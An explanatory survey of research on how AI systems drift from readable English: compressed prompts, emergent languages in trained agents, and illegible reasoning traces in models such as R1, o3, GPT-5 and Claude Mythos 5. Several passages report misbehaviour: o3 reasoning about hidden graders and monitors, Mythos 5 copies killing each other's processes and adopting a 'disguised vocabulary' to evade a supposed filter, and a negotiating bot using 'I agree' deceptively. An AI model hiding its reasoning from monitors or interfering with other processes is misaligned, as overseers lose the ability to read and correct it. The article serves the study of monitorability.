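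Zhu and colleagues gave university students the ten passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. The students did clearly worse on BabelTele than on the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate. According to a summary of the paper in the newsletter arxiviq, the students' accuracy was 56.1% on the originals and 35.8% on BabelTele. Guessing would give 25%, so by these figures they lost about two thirds of their advantage over chance.

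The gap is real, but its size is hard to estimate from this test, which had only 30 questions. The students did poorly even on plain English, and Gemini had written the compressed versions it was reading. The passages come from a benchmark published in 2022, so Gemini may have seen some of them in training.

A larger experiment tested whether the shorthand works between models. Six models each compressed passages from the same benchmark, and all six then answered 214 questions using each other's versions. With the original passages, they scored between 93.0% and 97.2%.

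| Model that wrote the shorthand | Accuracy when it read its own | Range across all six readers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 94.4% | 86.9–94.4% |
| GPT | 92.5% | 89.3–94.4% |
| Gemini | 88.3% | 79.1–88.3% |
| DeepSeek | 78.5% | 77.6–88.3% |
| Qwen | 74.3% | 72.0–85.5% |
| Kimi | 68.7% | 68.7–77.1% |

How well a model understands a compressed text depends mostly on which model wrote it, most likely because some writers leave out more of the information needed to answer the questions. Kimi understood its own text worst of all six readers but scored 90.2% on Claude's, which is evidence against each model having a private code that it understands best. Part of the difference between writers comes from how much they compress. On another benchmark, GPT-5.4 shortened documents by about 75% and Gemini by more than 95%. But Gemini's versions were easier to use than those of Qwen and Kimi, which shortened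 documents less, so compression rate doesn't explain all of the difference.

A model may also need to reason longer about a compressed text. DeepSeek's reasoning grew from 473 tokens with the original passages to 2,493 with Kimi's versions, which offsets some of the tokens saved by compression. With GPT's versions, it grew only to 773. Models can also fail to understand very dense text. *CompactPrompt* (2025), which replaces repeated phrases with short placeholders, warns that too many placeholders make a prompt harder for models to interpret.

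It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires giving up readability. Zhu and colleagues tested compressed records of long conversations, which an assistant might keep as its memory. Accuracy was 64.8% with the full records, which used about 2,820 tokens per question. Plain summaries scored 61.1% with 1,366 tokens, and BabelTele's unreadable text scored 1.4 points higher, 62.5%, with 1,382. On long documents, BabelTele's advantage grew with heavier compression, because plain summaries lost accuracy faster.

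### Compression without words

Some methods compress a prompt into activations instead of shorter text. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) trained models to compress a prompt into a few special *gist tokens* placed after it. They stopped all later tokens from drawing on the prompt directly, so anything the model needed from it had to pass through the activations at the gist tokens. The model learned what to store there through ordinary training on instructions. A developer can compute these activations once and reuse them whenever the prompt recurs. The method compressed prompts by up to 26 times with little loss of quality. It cut computation by up to 40%, but running time by only 4.2%.

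Later methods extend the idea to long documents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes AutoCompressors, which process a document in segments and pass each segment's gist tokens to all later ones. According to *CompLLM* (2025), methods that use learned vectors usually compress more and lose less accuracy than methods that produce text. But the vector methods need access to the model's internals, while compressed text works with any model that accepts text.

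Someone who can't follow BabelTele can at least translate the Chinese and look up the symbols. A gist token consists of lists of numbers that one particular model has learned to use, so it has no words to look up.

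## Why do agents trained to cooperate drift away from English?

A gist token works because a model learns to write and read it at the same time. Ordinary words can take on new meanings in the same way when two models train together.

### Two perfect codes for two objects

Researchers often study this with *referential games*. In a simple version, one model, the speaker, receives a circle and a square, with one marked as the target. It sends a symbol to a second model, the listener, which receives the same shapes without the mark. The listener picks a shape, and both models receive a reward of 1 if it is the target and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then trains both models on this reward.

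Suppose the only symbols are the words "circle" and "square". The speaker has four possible rules, since it can send either word for either shape, and the listener has four rules for turning words into shapes. Of the 16 combinations, two always succeed and earn the same reward: both models use the words as English speakers do, or both swap their meanings. Two combinations always fail, because one model uses the English meanings and the other uses the swapped ones. The remaining 12 succeed half the time, because at least one model ignores its input.

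With n objects and V symbols, the number of codes that give every object its own symbol is

$$\frac{V!}{(V-n)!}$$

For ten objects and 100 words, that is about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> codes, and the usual English names are one of them.

Two agents that start out using English are partly protected from drift. If the speaker swaps its two words while the listener keeps to English, the reward falls from 1 to 0, so both have to change together. Extra words in the vocabulary weaken this protection. Suppose the vocabulary also contains "punk", and the listener happens to pick the circle whenever it receives an unfamiliar word. The speaker then loses no reward by sending "punk" for the circle, and each success strengthens the new meaning.

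### Codes that start from nothing

Agents that begin without any language have no incentive to develop English. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker and a listener from scratch to tell similar pictures apart, using messages of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100. The listener picked the right picture 98% of the time. People given the same messages were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

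Invented codes sometimes have a structure like that of human language. Kahn (2026) reports in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that agents trained by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel at OpenAI to coordinate on tasks developed a compositional language, in which messages combine parts that have their own meanings, as "red circle" does. But Lazaridou and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Satwik Kottur and colleagues in which the agents' codes lacked the compositional patterns of human language, so success at a task evidently doesn't guarantee a code with reusable parts.

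Agents trained to cooperate don't necessarily develop a short code. In human languages, common words tend to be short, but Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2019 that agents not penalized for length gave frequent meanings long messages.

### The negotiating bots

Agents can drift away from English even when they start from it. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models at Facebook to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own point values for the items and couldn't see the other's. The models first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, which made them fluent but too willing to compromise. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for better deals. When both agents learned at once, their messages moved away from human language. Lewis's slides for a talk on this work, titled *Deal of No Deal?*, give examples such as "balls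 have zero to me to me to me to me", with "to me" repeating many more times.

Lewis and colleagues kept one agent fixed as the model that imitated people, and gave the second agent one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The second agent's perplexity on human messages then rose only from 5.5 to 5.9, and part of that rise may reflect different bargaining rather than worse English. Few people who later negotiated with the bots seemed to realize they were talking to machines.

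The British newspaper the Telegraph reported in 2017 that Facebook had shut the robots down after they invented their own language. But according to Kahn, the researchers adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the research continued. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) quotes a post by one of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

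Kahn describes the bots' language as an efficient shorthand and translates "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. Lewis's slides don't include a translation, and the long runs of "to me" look inefficient, more like the result of a reward with no penalty for extra words.

Training with a fixed partner kept the agent's language English, but the agent still adapted to that partner's weaknesses. It averaged 7.1 points to its opponent's 4.2 against the imitation model, but only 4.3 to 5.0 against people. Repeating the same demand worked well on the imitation model, while people often walked away. Another version, which simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message, sometimes opened with "I agree" and then made a counteroffer. In the human dialogues, messages that opened this way usually came just before a deal, so the simulated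 partner probably tended to accept. The phrase still looked like English, but the model used it for its effect on the partner.

### The translation game

To measure drift precisely, researchers need to know what each message was supposed to mean. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used translation for this. One model translated a French sentence into English, and a second model translated that English into German. They first trained the models separately on translated talks, then together on captions for about 30,000 pictures. The second model learned to produce the correct German. The first model's reward for an English message m was the log-probability that the second model gave to the correct German:

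$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid m)$$

The reward doesn't depend on whether m is good English, or English at all. Lee and colleagues also had correct English captions, but used them only to measure the drift.

They also tested two additions to the reward. The first was a language-model constraint, the log-probability of the message under a separate model of English. The second was *visual grounding*, a score for how well another model could match the message to the captioned picture. With both, the reward was

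$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid m) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(m) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{picture} \mid m)$$

where each β sets the weight of a constraint. The table gives the results in BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. The language model here learned from Wikipedia articles.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training only | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second model trained further, first model fixed | 27.2 | 22.4 |
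| Both trained, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With visual grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With the language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With both constraints | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When the models were trained on the task reward alone, the German improved by about 8 points while the English lost about 15. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", and the second model still produced German describing an older man in a black shirt. In one run, "punk" replaced "child" in 15 of 35 captions, although nothing in the training data connected the two words. The first model's messages also ran on because nothing rewarded it for stopping, so Lee and colleagues capped their length.

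The language-model constraint made the messages look more like English, but it couldn't measure whether their meaning was right, because the language model had no access to the French sentence or the picture. Lee and colleagues imagine two agents that use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. The actual effect was milder. Without constraints, the first model produced 22% of the uses of "to" in the reference translations, and adding the language model raised this to 55%. But nouns rose only from 38% to 39%, and adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. The language model rewarded common tokens, and the messages filled up with quotation marks. Visual grounding raised nouns to 43% and adjectives back to 33%, and Lee and colleagues saw no more swaps like "punk" for "child".

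Grounding in pictures helped, but much of the benefit came from training the language model on the kind of English expected. A model trained on picture captions gave an English score of 25.1 without grounding, higher than the Wikipedia model with grounding. With both the caption model and grounding, the score reached 26.2, close to its starting value.

Both constraints also improved the German. The first model had to change for the German to get this good, but it could do so without abandoning English. Lee and colleagues suggest the constraints helped by narrowing the search to a more stable set of messages.

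### Three kinds of drift

A message can also be fluent and true but have a private meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues studied this with cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. They started with a model that had learned to write captions, then trained it to describe a target picture so that a listener could tell it from a similar one. They distinguish three kinds of drift:

- *Structural drift* is a loss of grammar and fluency. They measured it by the log-probability of the message under an ordinary language model.
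- *Semantic drift* means that the words no longer fit the picture. They measured it by the log-probability of the message under a captioning model that sees the picture, and by overlap with human captions.
- *Pragmatic drift* means that the listener interprets a message differently from a person. Their rough measure was how much better the listener did than people given the same messages.

The listener in these experiments learned along with the speaker. On the harder pairs of pictures, the results were:

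| Speaker | Listener correct | People correct | Log-probability of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Reward, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% | −442 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Reranking by a learned score | 92% | 81% | −10.2 |
| Reranking with a model of the listener | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the speaker wrote messages that repeated the last word, like "it is camping camping". Penalizing the speaker for diverging from the original captioning model restored most of the grammar. But some messages were still wrong, such as "mike is sitting on the tent", and people did worse with this speaker than with the captioning model, which had never been trained for the game.

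Reranking worked much better. Lazaridou and colleagues froze the captioning model, had it write 20 captions for the target, and trained only a small component to choose one. The version that did best with people estimated how likely a listener was to pick the target after each caption, and combined that with the caption's probability. The captioning model's grammar can't deteriorate, because its weights never change. But the choice of captions can still introduce drift. The simpler reranker sometimes chose captions that used "tree" for the ground.

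In a further test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When only the reranker learned from the reward, the listener got 88% right and people got 92%. When training also changed how both agents processed images, the listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. One message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both pictures, so people could only guess, but the listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the message might have come to mean that the hat was yellow, or even that the target picture was darker. The gap is fairly small, but it shows that a private code can use ordinary sentences that would pass a check for grammar and truth.

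Lazaridou and colleagues reduced the problem for most speakers by using a fixed listener, trained in advance on human captions, to provide the reward. People's success rate with the KL-penalized speaker rose from 69% to 75%, and with the simpler reranker from 81% to 86%. A speaker trained on captioning and the game together did slightly worse with the fixed listener.

### Filtering out drift by imitation

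*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) lets the speaker drift for a while and then filters out much of the drift. The method borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. The first student is a speaker already trained on English. A copy of it, the teacher, trains with a listener on the task and drifts a little. The teacher then writes messages for many examples, and the student learns to imitate them for a limited number of steps. A copy of the improved student becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats.

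The limit matters because a learner picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions. Lu and colleagues checked this in the translation game. After most rounds of imitation, an ordinary language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, even though the student had learned from the teacher's messages.

Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level. Lu and colleagues also tried mixing in human translations throughout training. The English still drifted when the human examples had a small weight. A large weight prevented this drift, but the German score ended 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning.

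They then stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training. Each time, the English score dropped sharply while the German kept improving. This is good evidence that an unstable start didn't cause the drift, since the English drifted even after a long stable period.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that this method leaves models worse at predicting human text, while the other method, mixing in human examples, can make training collapse at a late stage. They combined the two to reduce both problems.

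### What changes with large language models

These models were tiny by current standards, and the translators had learned English only from a collection of talks. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) notes that research on emergent languages usually trains fairly small models to communicate, whereas newer work on communication between language models starts with large pretrained models and tries to preserve their abilities. The amount of drift in the older experiments is therefore a poor guide to how far a large model would drift.

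Large models don't seem to develop a private language just from talking to each other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe abstract shapes to each other over many rounds. People who play this game shorten their descriptions, so that a long phrase about an orange dinosaur becomes "the dinosaur". Late in a session, human pairs used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start, while the GPT-5 pairs still used about 90%. The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds by giving long descriptions every time.

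Wang and colleagues also compared rounds in which different pairs had described the same shape. Agents that had never interacted shared as much vocabulary as real partners did, so the overlap came from the models' common habits rather than from an agreement between partners. But the agents had limited opportunity to form agreements. They weren't penalized for using more words, and a session ended as soon as an agent revealed a shape's label, so each shape came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

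The agents' weights also stayed fixed, so no reward could reinforce a new meaning. Kahn makes the same point about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where some posts in early 2026 seemed to call for a secret language. The models behind the posts were no longer in training, and their training data included science fiction and probably news coverage of Facebook's negotiating bots.

Training can shorten large models' messages without making them unreadable. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker based on Gemma-3-12B, a model that handles text and images. In each round, the speaker wrote four descriptions of a target picture, and a listener model guessed the picture from each one. Training favored the shortest successful description over any that was longer or led to a wrong guess.

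The trained speaker then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With abstract shapes, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The speaker dropped function words first, as people do in these games. The listeners could follow the shortened messages because they had seen the earlier descriptions, though someone who saw only the last round might mistake the shortening for structural drift. Listeners also responded faster to this speaker than to speakers that kept their descriptions long.

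The score had to reward both success and brevity. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, messages grew 7% longer over the game, and when they rewarded only brevity, a model listener's accuracy fell almost to chance. Other training data can also produce short, stable names. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained models on repeated references from television scripts, and the models then formed conventions in a game played with words instead of pictures.

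Vaduguru and colleagues trained only the speaker. For the photographs, the listener had learned from human captions and stayed fixed, so the speaker couldn't change how it interpreted a word. The earlier experiments suggest that this helped keep the messages readable, but Vaduguru and colleagues didn't test it by training both models together. A model that learns to reason has no fixed listener, because the model being trained is also the one that reads its traces.

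## How unreadable have the reasoning traces of trained models become?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to reason without first imitating worked examples. Its developers suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded attempts for reaching the correct answer and for putting the reasoning between two markers. During training, its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

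DeepSeek also found the traces hard to read. Some mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of the model's pretraining. Other changes did not make the traces harder to read. For example, the word "wait" suddenly became more common partway through training, and in one trace the model interrupts a derivation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." For its main model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. It still often saw mixed languages in the second round of reinforcement learning, particularly when the questions were in several languages.

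Researchers have since found other kinds of unusual reasoning text. These kinds require different measurements, and a model can show one without the others.

| Kind of text | What it looks like | Models with reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Language mixing | Foreign words inside English reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Mythos 5 |
| Terse shorthand | Missing grammar, symbols, invented jargon | GPT-5, Claude Mythos 5 |
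| Shifted meanings | Familiar words with unfamiliar uses | o3, GPT-5 |
| Repetitive loops | The same few words over and over | o3, GPT-5.3-Codex |

### Counting foreign script

Language mixing is the easiest kind of unreadability to count, because a program can look for characters outside the Latin alphabet. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, did this for a near-final version of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

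That is a 34-fold increase over GPT-5, though more than 99% of the tokens were still in Latin script. Apollo also found that the foreign words often made sense in context, replacing an English word in an otherwise English sentence, so someone who knew both languages could probably follow the sentence. The foreign words were more common when the reasoning had already degraded into repetitive loops.

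This kind of count only roughly measures how much a reader would miss. It leaves out German words in an English sentence, because German uses the Latin alphabet. It also counts tokens rather than words, and a foreign word may take more tokens than its English equivalent. One foreign word may matter little in a long calculation, but a lot if it names the file the model is about to delete.

### A score for illegibility, and a faulty server

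In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tried to measure whether the traces of 14 models make sense, which character counts can't show. R1 answered 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, three times each. Jose removed the answer choices to make the questions harder. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning for illegibility, so a higher score means a less readable trace, the reverse of Emmons and colleagues' scale.

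R1-Zero had an average illegibility score of 4.59, R1 4.30, and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ 3.78. Smaller models trained on R1's output averaged about 3.3, and Claude models were noticeably more legible. The worst traces mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters. One R1 trace, for a question about counting the products of a chemical reaction, includes "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". The final answers were still perfectly coherent. Jose also found that traces became less legible as questions got harder, and that larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way.

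Much of R1's gibberish now appears to have come from the servers running it. R1's weights are public, so many companies host it. Jose used OpenRouter, which passes requests on to such companies, and the requests went to a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reports having used R1 extensively and seldom seen traces like these. But a badly configured server could make the model produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", text whose words look almost randomly chosen.

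To test this, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again with a different host, Novita, and left everything else the same:

| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (second run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Most illegible traces | About a fifth scored 7 or more | None scored above 5 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

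The accuracy figures help to show which host was at fault. If Novita had been running a damaged copy of R1 that happened to write more clearly, it should have done worse on the questions. Both hosts also appear to have stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference.

The gap was widest on the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, with average scores of 7 or more. Targon answered 78% of these wrong, and Novita 48%. Some of this gap would probably appear in any second run, because these questions were selected for having gone badly in the first. The difference across all 100 questions isn't affected by this selection.

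Jose replied that the new results were "pretty convincing" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He wrote that he should have tested how capable the model was on each host instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He thought the results for QwQ probably depended less on the choice of host, but he wasn't confident.

He had also heard that the grader scored legible but hard-to-follow reasoning too harshly, though he considered this a smaller problem. There are signs of this in the second run too. Only three of Novita's traces scored as high as 5, and GPT-4o's criticisms of them included complex chemical notation and a convoluted process for naming a compound, which a chemist might follow without trouble. Such harsh grading could also explain part of the link between illegibility and difficulty, because harder questions need more technical reasoning.

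The second run covered only R1, so it doesn't show how much of R1-Zero's score came from hosting. Outside hosting might have contributed to the high average in Jose's study, but DeepSeek also found R1-Zero's output hard to read without using an outside host.

### Cutting out the illegible part

Jose also tested whether models could answer as accurately without the illegible text. He cut traces off at a legibility threshold, inserted what remained as the start of the model's output, and had the model answer from there. Accuracy fell by 53%. If this is a relative drop, a model that had answered 60% of questions correctly would now answer about 28% correctly.

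This drop in accuracy suggests that the gibberish helped the model, but cutting a trace short also removes any readable reasoning that came later. A model forced to stop halfway through a clear trace would probably lose accuracy too. Separating the two effects would require cutting equally long pieces from legible traces and comparing the drops in accuracy.

Illegible text might be better than no reasoning at all but worse than plain English, so even a clean result would leave open which of the two it should be compared with. The second run supports the view that R1 does better with legible reasoning, since it got more answers right when its traces were readable. But the run doesn't show how R1 would have done if it had skipped the illegible text. nostalgebraist suspected that skipping it would have made little difference, but hadn't tested this.

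Jose had taken another approach, collecting 100 answers to each of 100 questions and comparing the legibility of the reasoning traces with their correctness. If gibberish generally hurt the model's reasoning, the more legible traces should have been correct more often, but overall there was very little correlation. On many individual questions, legibility and accuracy were correlated, positively for some questions and negatively for others.

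### The vocabulary of o3

Poor hosting is much less likely to explain the strange text in the reasoning of o3, because OpenAI, which released the model in April 2025, runs it itself. In a 2025 study led by Bronson Schoen on training models not to scheme (pursue hidden goals), Apollo Research and OpenAI compared how often words occurred in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text. "Marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning on GPQA science questions and 6,943 times as frequent on alignment tests. "Overshadow" was up to about 60,000 times as frequent.

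Ratios this large are possible partly because the words are normally rare. If a word normally appears once in a million words, making it 8,344 times as frequent brings it to about once in every 120, or several times on a page. The high rate on science questions also means that models don't use this vocabulary only when they might have something to hide.

In nostalgebraist's experience, a typical o3 trace on a GPQA question starts out odd but legible and soon fills with words such as "vantage", "parted" and "illusions". In one trace about the shape of a molecule, the line "But vantage illusions parted" appears by itself between steps of the chemistry. R1's traces on such questions are long but usually fluent throughout.

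Some of these words also form repetitive loops. When a user asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of them, its reasoning repeated a 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it already contained the words. Such loops are much rarer in the few published traces from an earlier version of o3, before its safety training, though those traces are odd in other ways.

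Schoen has read a great many of these traces and discussed them on a podcast in August 2026. According to *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("AI is getting harder and harder for humans to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026), he estimated that the odd words keep roughly their English meaning about a third of the time, and he couldn't tell what they meant in the other two thirds. The estimate is one reader's impression rather than a count, but it suggests that neither "jargon" nor "noise" fits every use.

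Some words seemed to have regular uses. The model often wrote "craft" when it was about to turn its private reasoning into an answer for the user, as in "let's craft message to final". It also tended to use "Myself", capitalized, for the copy of the model doing the task.

GPT-5 uses some of the same vocabulary. The METR excerpt with "Ear illusions" also contains the lines "Now sedation" and "Now Balanced", and stray pairs of quotation marks where words should be. Other lines in the excerpt are clear, such as "Now to code." METR labelled the excerpt as cherry-picked, so it shows how strange GPT-5's reasoning can get but not how often that happens.

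### Ordinary words with new uses

A word like "marinade" is easy to spot in a discussion of chemistry, but "scoreboard" is harder because it can seem to belong. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked several such words through part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They were studying reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when grading and monitoring aren't part of the task's scenario. For instance, in a scenario about a company's records, the model might wonder whether a hidden program will check its work.

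Early in this stage of training, o3 rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to graders or monitors outside the scenario. Someone reading a single late trace might think "scoreboard" referred to part of the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many traces by hand to identify these words, while words like "illusions" and "disclaim" stood out more.

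A frequency count could show that "scoreboard" had become more common, but not that its meaning had changed. To measure that, someone has to decide what each use refers to, which isn't always clear from the context.

The word "Redwood" is an example of the difficulty. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but wrongly credited it to Redwood. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the word in connection with almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or AI safety, so the model may not simply have been mistaken about who ran the test. "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI" in their five test environments, and its highest rate in any of them was 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens. It also appeared next to names such as "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety", apparently when the model was recalling or inventing similar tasks. All five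 environments tested alignment, so some mention of safety organisations was to be expected.

The earlier version of o3 could write ungrammatical sentences that were still fairly easy to understand. In one trace about whether running code would be visible to a monitor, it wrote that "using code to compute is parted of conversation". Most readers would guess that "parted" means "part". They would have more trouble with "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test", because the words in brackets could mean several things or nothing.

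### Shorthand in Claude Mythos 5

Jose had found Claude models more legible than the others, and the hosting dispute gives no reason to doubt that. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June, describes the reasoning of a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5, as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. The difficulty usually comes from jargon and clipped sentences, but on rare occasions whole passages are almost completely illegible. The card also covers Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but different safeguards, though Anthropic tested mainly Mythos 5.

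Early users also complained that the model's writing was dense and hard to follow, and that the model explained less of its work without being asked. The clipped style therefore also appears in text written for users, not only in private reasoning.

The most extreme text came from training. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had two earlier Claude models summarize them and rate how surprising the behaviour was. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. In a few training environments, long traces filled with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emoji. The model usually returned to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. The review also found unexpected language switches and corrupted output, which earlier Claude models had shown as well.

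The worst environment was a card puzzle, a form of solitaire. Near the end of training, the model would begin a puzzle in understandable language, and in most of the long attempts the text gradually became incomprehensible. One line of the published example reads:

{6♠ J♦ 9♥ 2♣}-=-FOUR-💀💀💀💀

A reader can work out parts of this. Elsewhere in the trace, "FULL" follows groups of three cards, and "cell" seems to mean a space where the player can set a card aside. The line therefore probably means that a plan fails because it requires setting aside four cards when there is room for only three. "K♣→t2" looks like a move of the king of clubs to the second column. The trace also contains the German curse "verdammt", the name "THE-NEW-CANCER" for the jack of diamonds, and a long "AAAARGH" at the end.

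A patient reader who knows the puzzle can recover some of the plan from this trace, whereas no one has worked out what "vantage illusions parted" means. Much of the notation resembles what a person might scribble while playing. But the trace runs for many lines with hyphens in place of spaces, and the model keeps revising plans identified only by number. To follow it, the reader would have to remember what every abbreviation and number stood for.

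Anthropic presents this as an extreme example, and the card puzzle had the highest rate of illegible reasoning. The puzzle is an unusual task that rewards keeping track of many cards and moves at once, so these results don't show how often reasoning is illegible in everyday use.

A model can also write oddly because it is trying to avoid detection. In one internal run, Anthropic accidentally placed several copies of Mythos 5 in the same working directory to solve mathematics problems, and the copies began shutting down each other's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic found only one case of this conflict. Unlike o3's vocabulary, the disguised vocabulary was chosen deliberately within a single task.

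### How typical are these examples?

Most published examples of unreadable reasoning come from very long traces, difficult problems or tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Reasoning traces are generally more readable than these examples suggest. In a post on whether models can control their reasoning text, OpenAI describes models' reasoning today as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". A trace can contain strange passages and still be easy to monitor, because a monitor may need only a few clear sentences to detect a problem.

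Users can rarely check how readable the traces are, because the reasoning they see is often a summary written by another model. Techno 之王 describes research in which investigators extracted the original traces of several leading models and compared them with the summaries. The summaries systematically made the text sound more pleasant. In one case, a complaint that a task was annoying became a description of it as an exciting challenge. A summary can also read fluently when the original trace does not.

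## Does rewarding only the final answer force reasoning away from human language?

Sullivan and Koller argue that rewarding only the final answer does force reasoning away from human language, at least in the most capable models. Their October 2026 paper contains three theorems and an experiment, and they conclude that developers can't keep these models' reasoning easy to monitor without giving up performance. The theorems support a weaker claim, that a reward covering only the answer doesn't limit how far the reasoning can drift. They don't show that a model has to write unreadable reasoning to perform well.

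### A measure of drift

Given a problem x, people would write all sorts of reasoning z and then an answer y. Sullivan and Koller call the distribution of these pairs human language, written here as H. The model has its own distribution π over the same pairs. Its language drift is the KL divergence from people to the model, averaged over problems:

$$LD(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{KL}\big(H(z,y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(z,y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

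In this direction, the divergence is large when the model has almost stopped writing something that people write. Nobody knows H exactly, so nobody can calculate a real model's drift, and the definition is useful mainly for proofs. Sullivan and Koller also assume that people give every possible trace and every possible answer, including wrong ones, at least a tiny probability.

### What the theorems prove

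Under outcome-based reinforcement learning, drift has no upper limit:

$$\sup LD(\pi_n) = \infty$$

Here "sup" means the smallest ceiling that no run exceeds, taken over all training runs from a given starting model π<sub>0</sub> in which the reward never falls below its starting level. To prove this, Sullivan and Koller construct such a run. For each problem, they take the trace that people are least likely to write and follow it with the correct answer. Let π\* be a model that always writes this pair. They then blend it with the starting model in growing proportion:

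$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \frac{n}{n+1}\,\pi^*$$

The expected reward never falls, because π\* always answers correctly. Meanwhile the probability of every other trace shrinks towards zero. People still write those other traces, so the divergence grows without limit.

The same proof would work if π\* always wrote a worked solution from a textbook. Any student could follow it, but the measured drift would still be infinite because π\* would have stopped writing everything else that people write. The measure therefore counts a loss of variety as drift. The theorem is connected to readability only because the reward doesn't prevent π\* from using the strangest trace available, just as the two traces about the price of eggs earned the same reward.

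For supervised fine-tuning, Sullivan and Koller prove that drift stays below some finite number γ. They split it into two parts, where D is the distribution of the training examples:

$$LD(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{KL}(H \,\|\, D) + \mathbb{E}_{(z,y) \sim H} \ln \frac{D(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)} \right]$$

One part is the distance from human language to the examples, which training can't change. The other part depends on how badly the model matches the examples. Sullivan and Koller bound this mismatch using the training loss and the largest ratio between a text's probability under H and its probability under D. They assume the loss never rises during training, so the initial bound holds throughout.

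The bound is finite only if the examples give every possible text some probability. A real collection of a few thousand solutions leaves out nearly everything that a person might write, so D has to be an idealized source of examples rather than the collection itself. The bound can also be very large if the examples are far from human language. Sullivan and Koller's claim is only about the maximum drift, and they note that a particular fine-tuning run can drift more than a particular reinforcement learning run.

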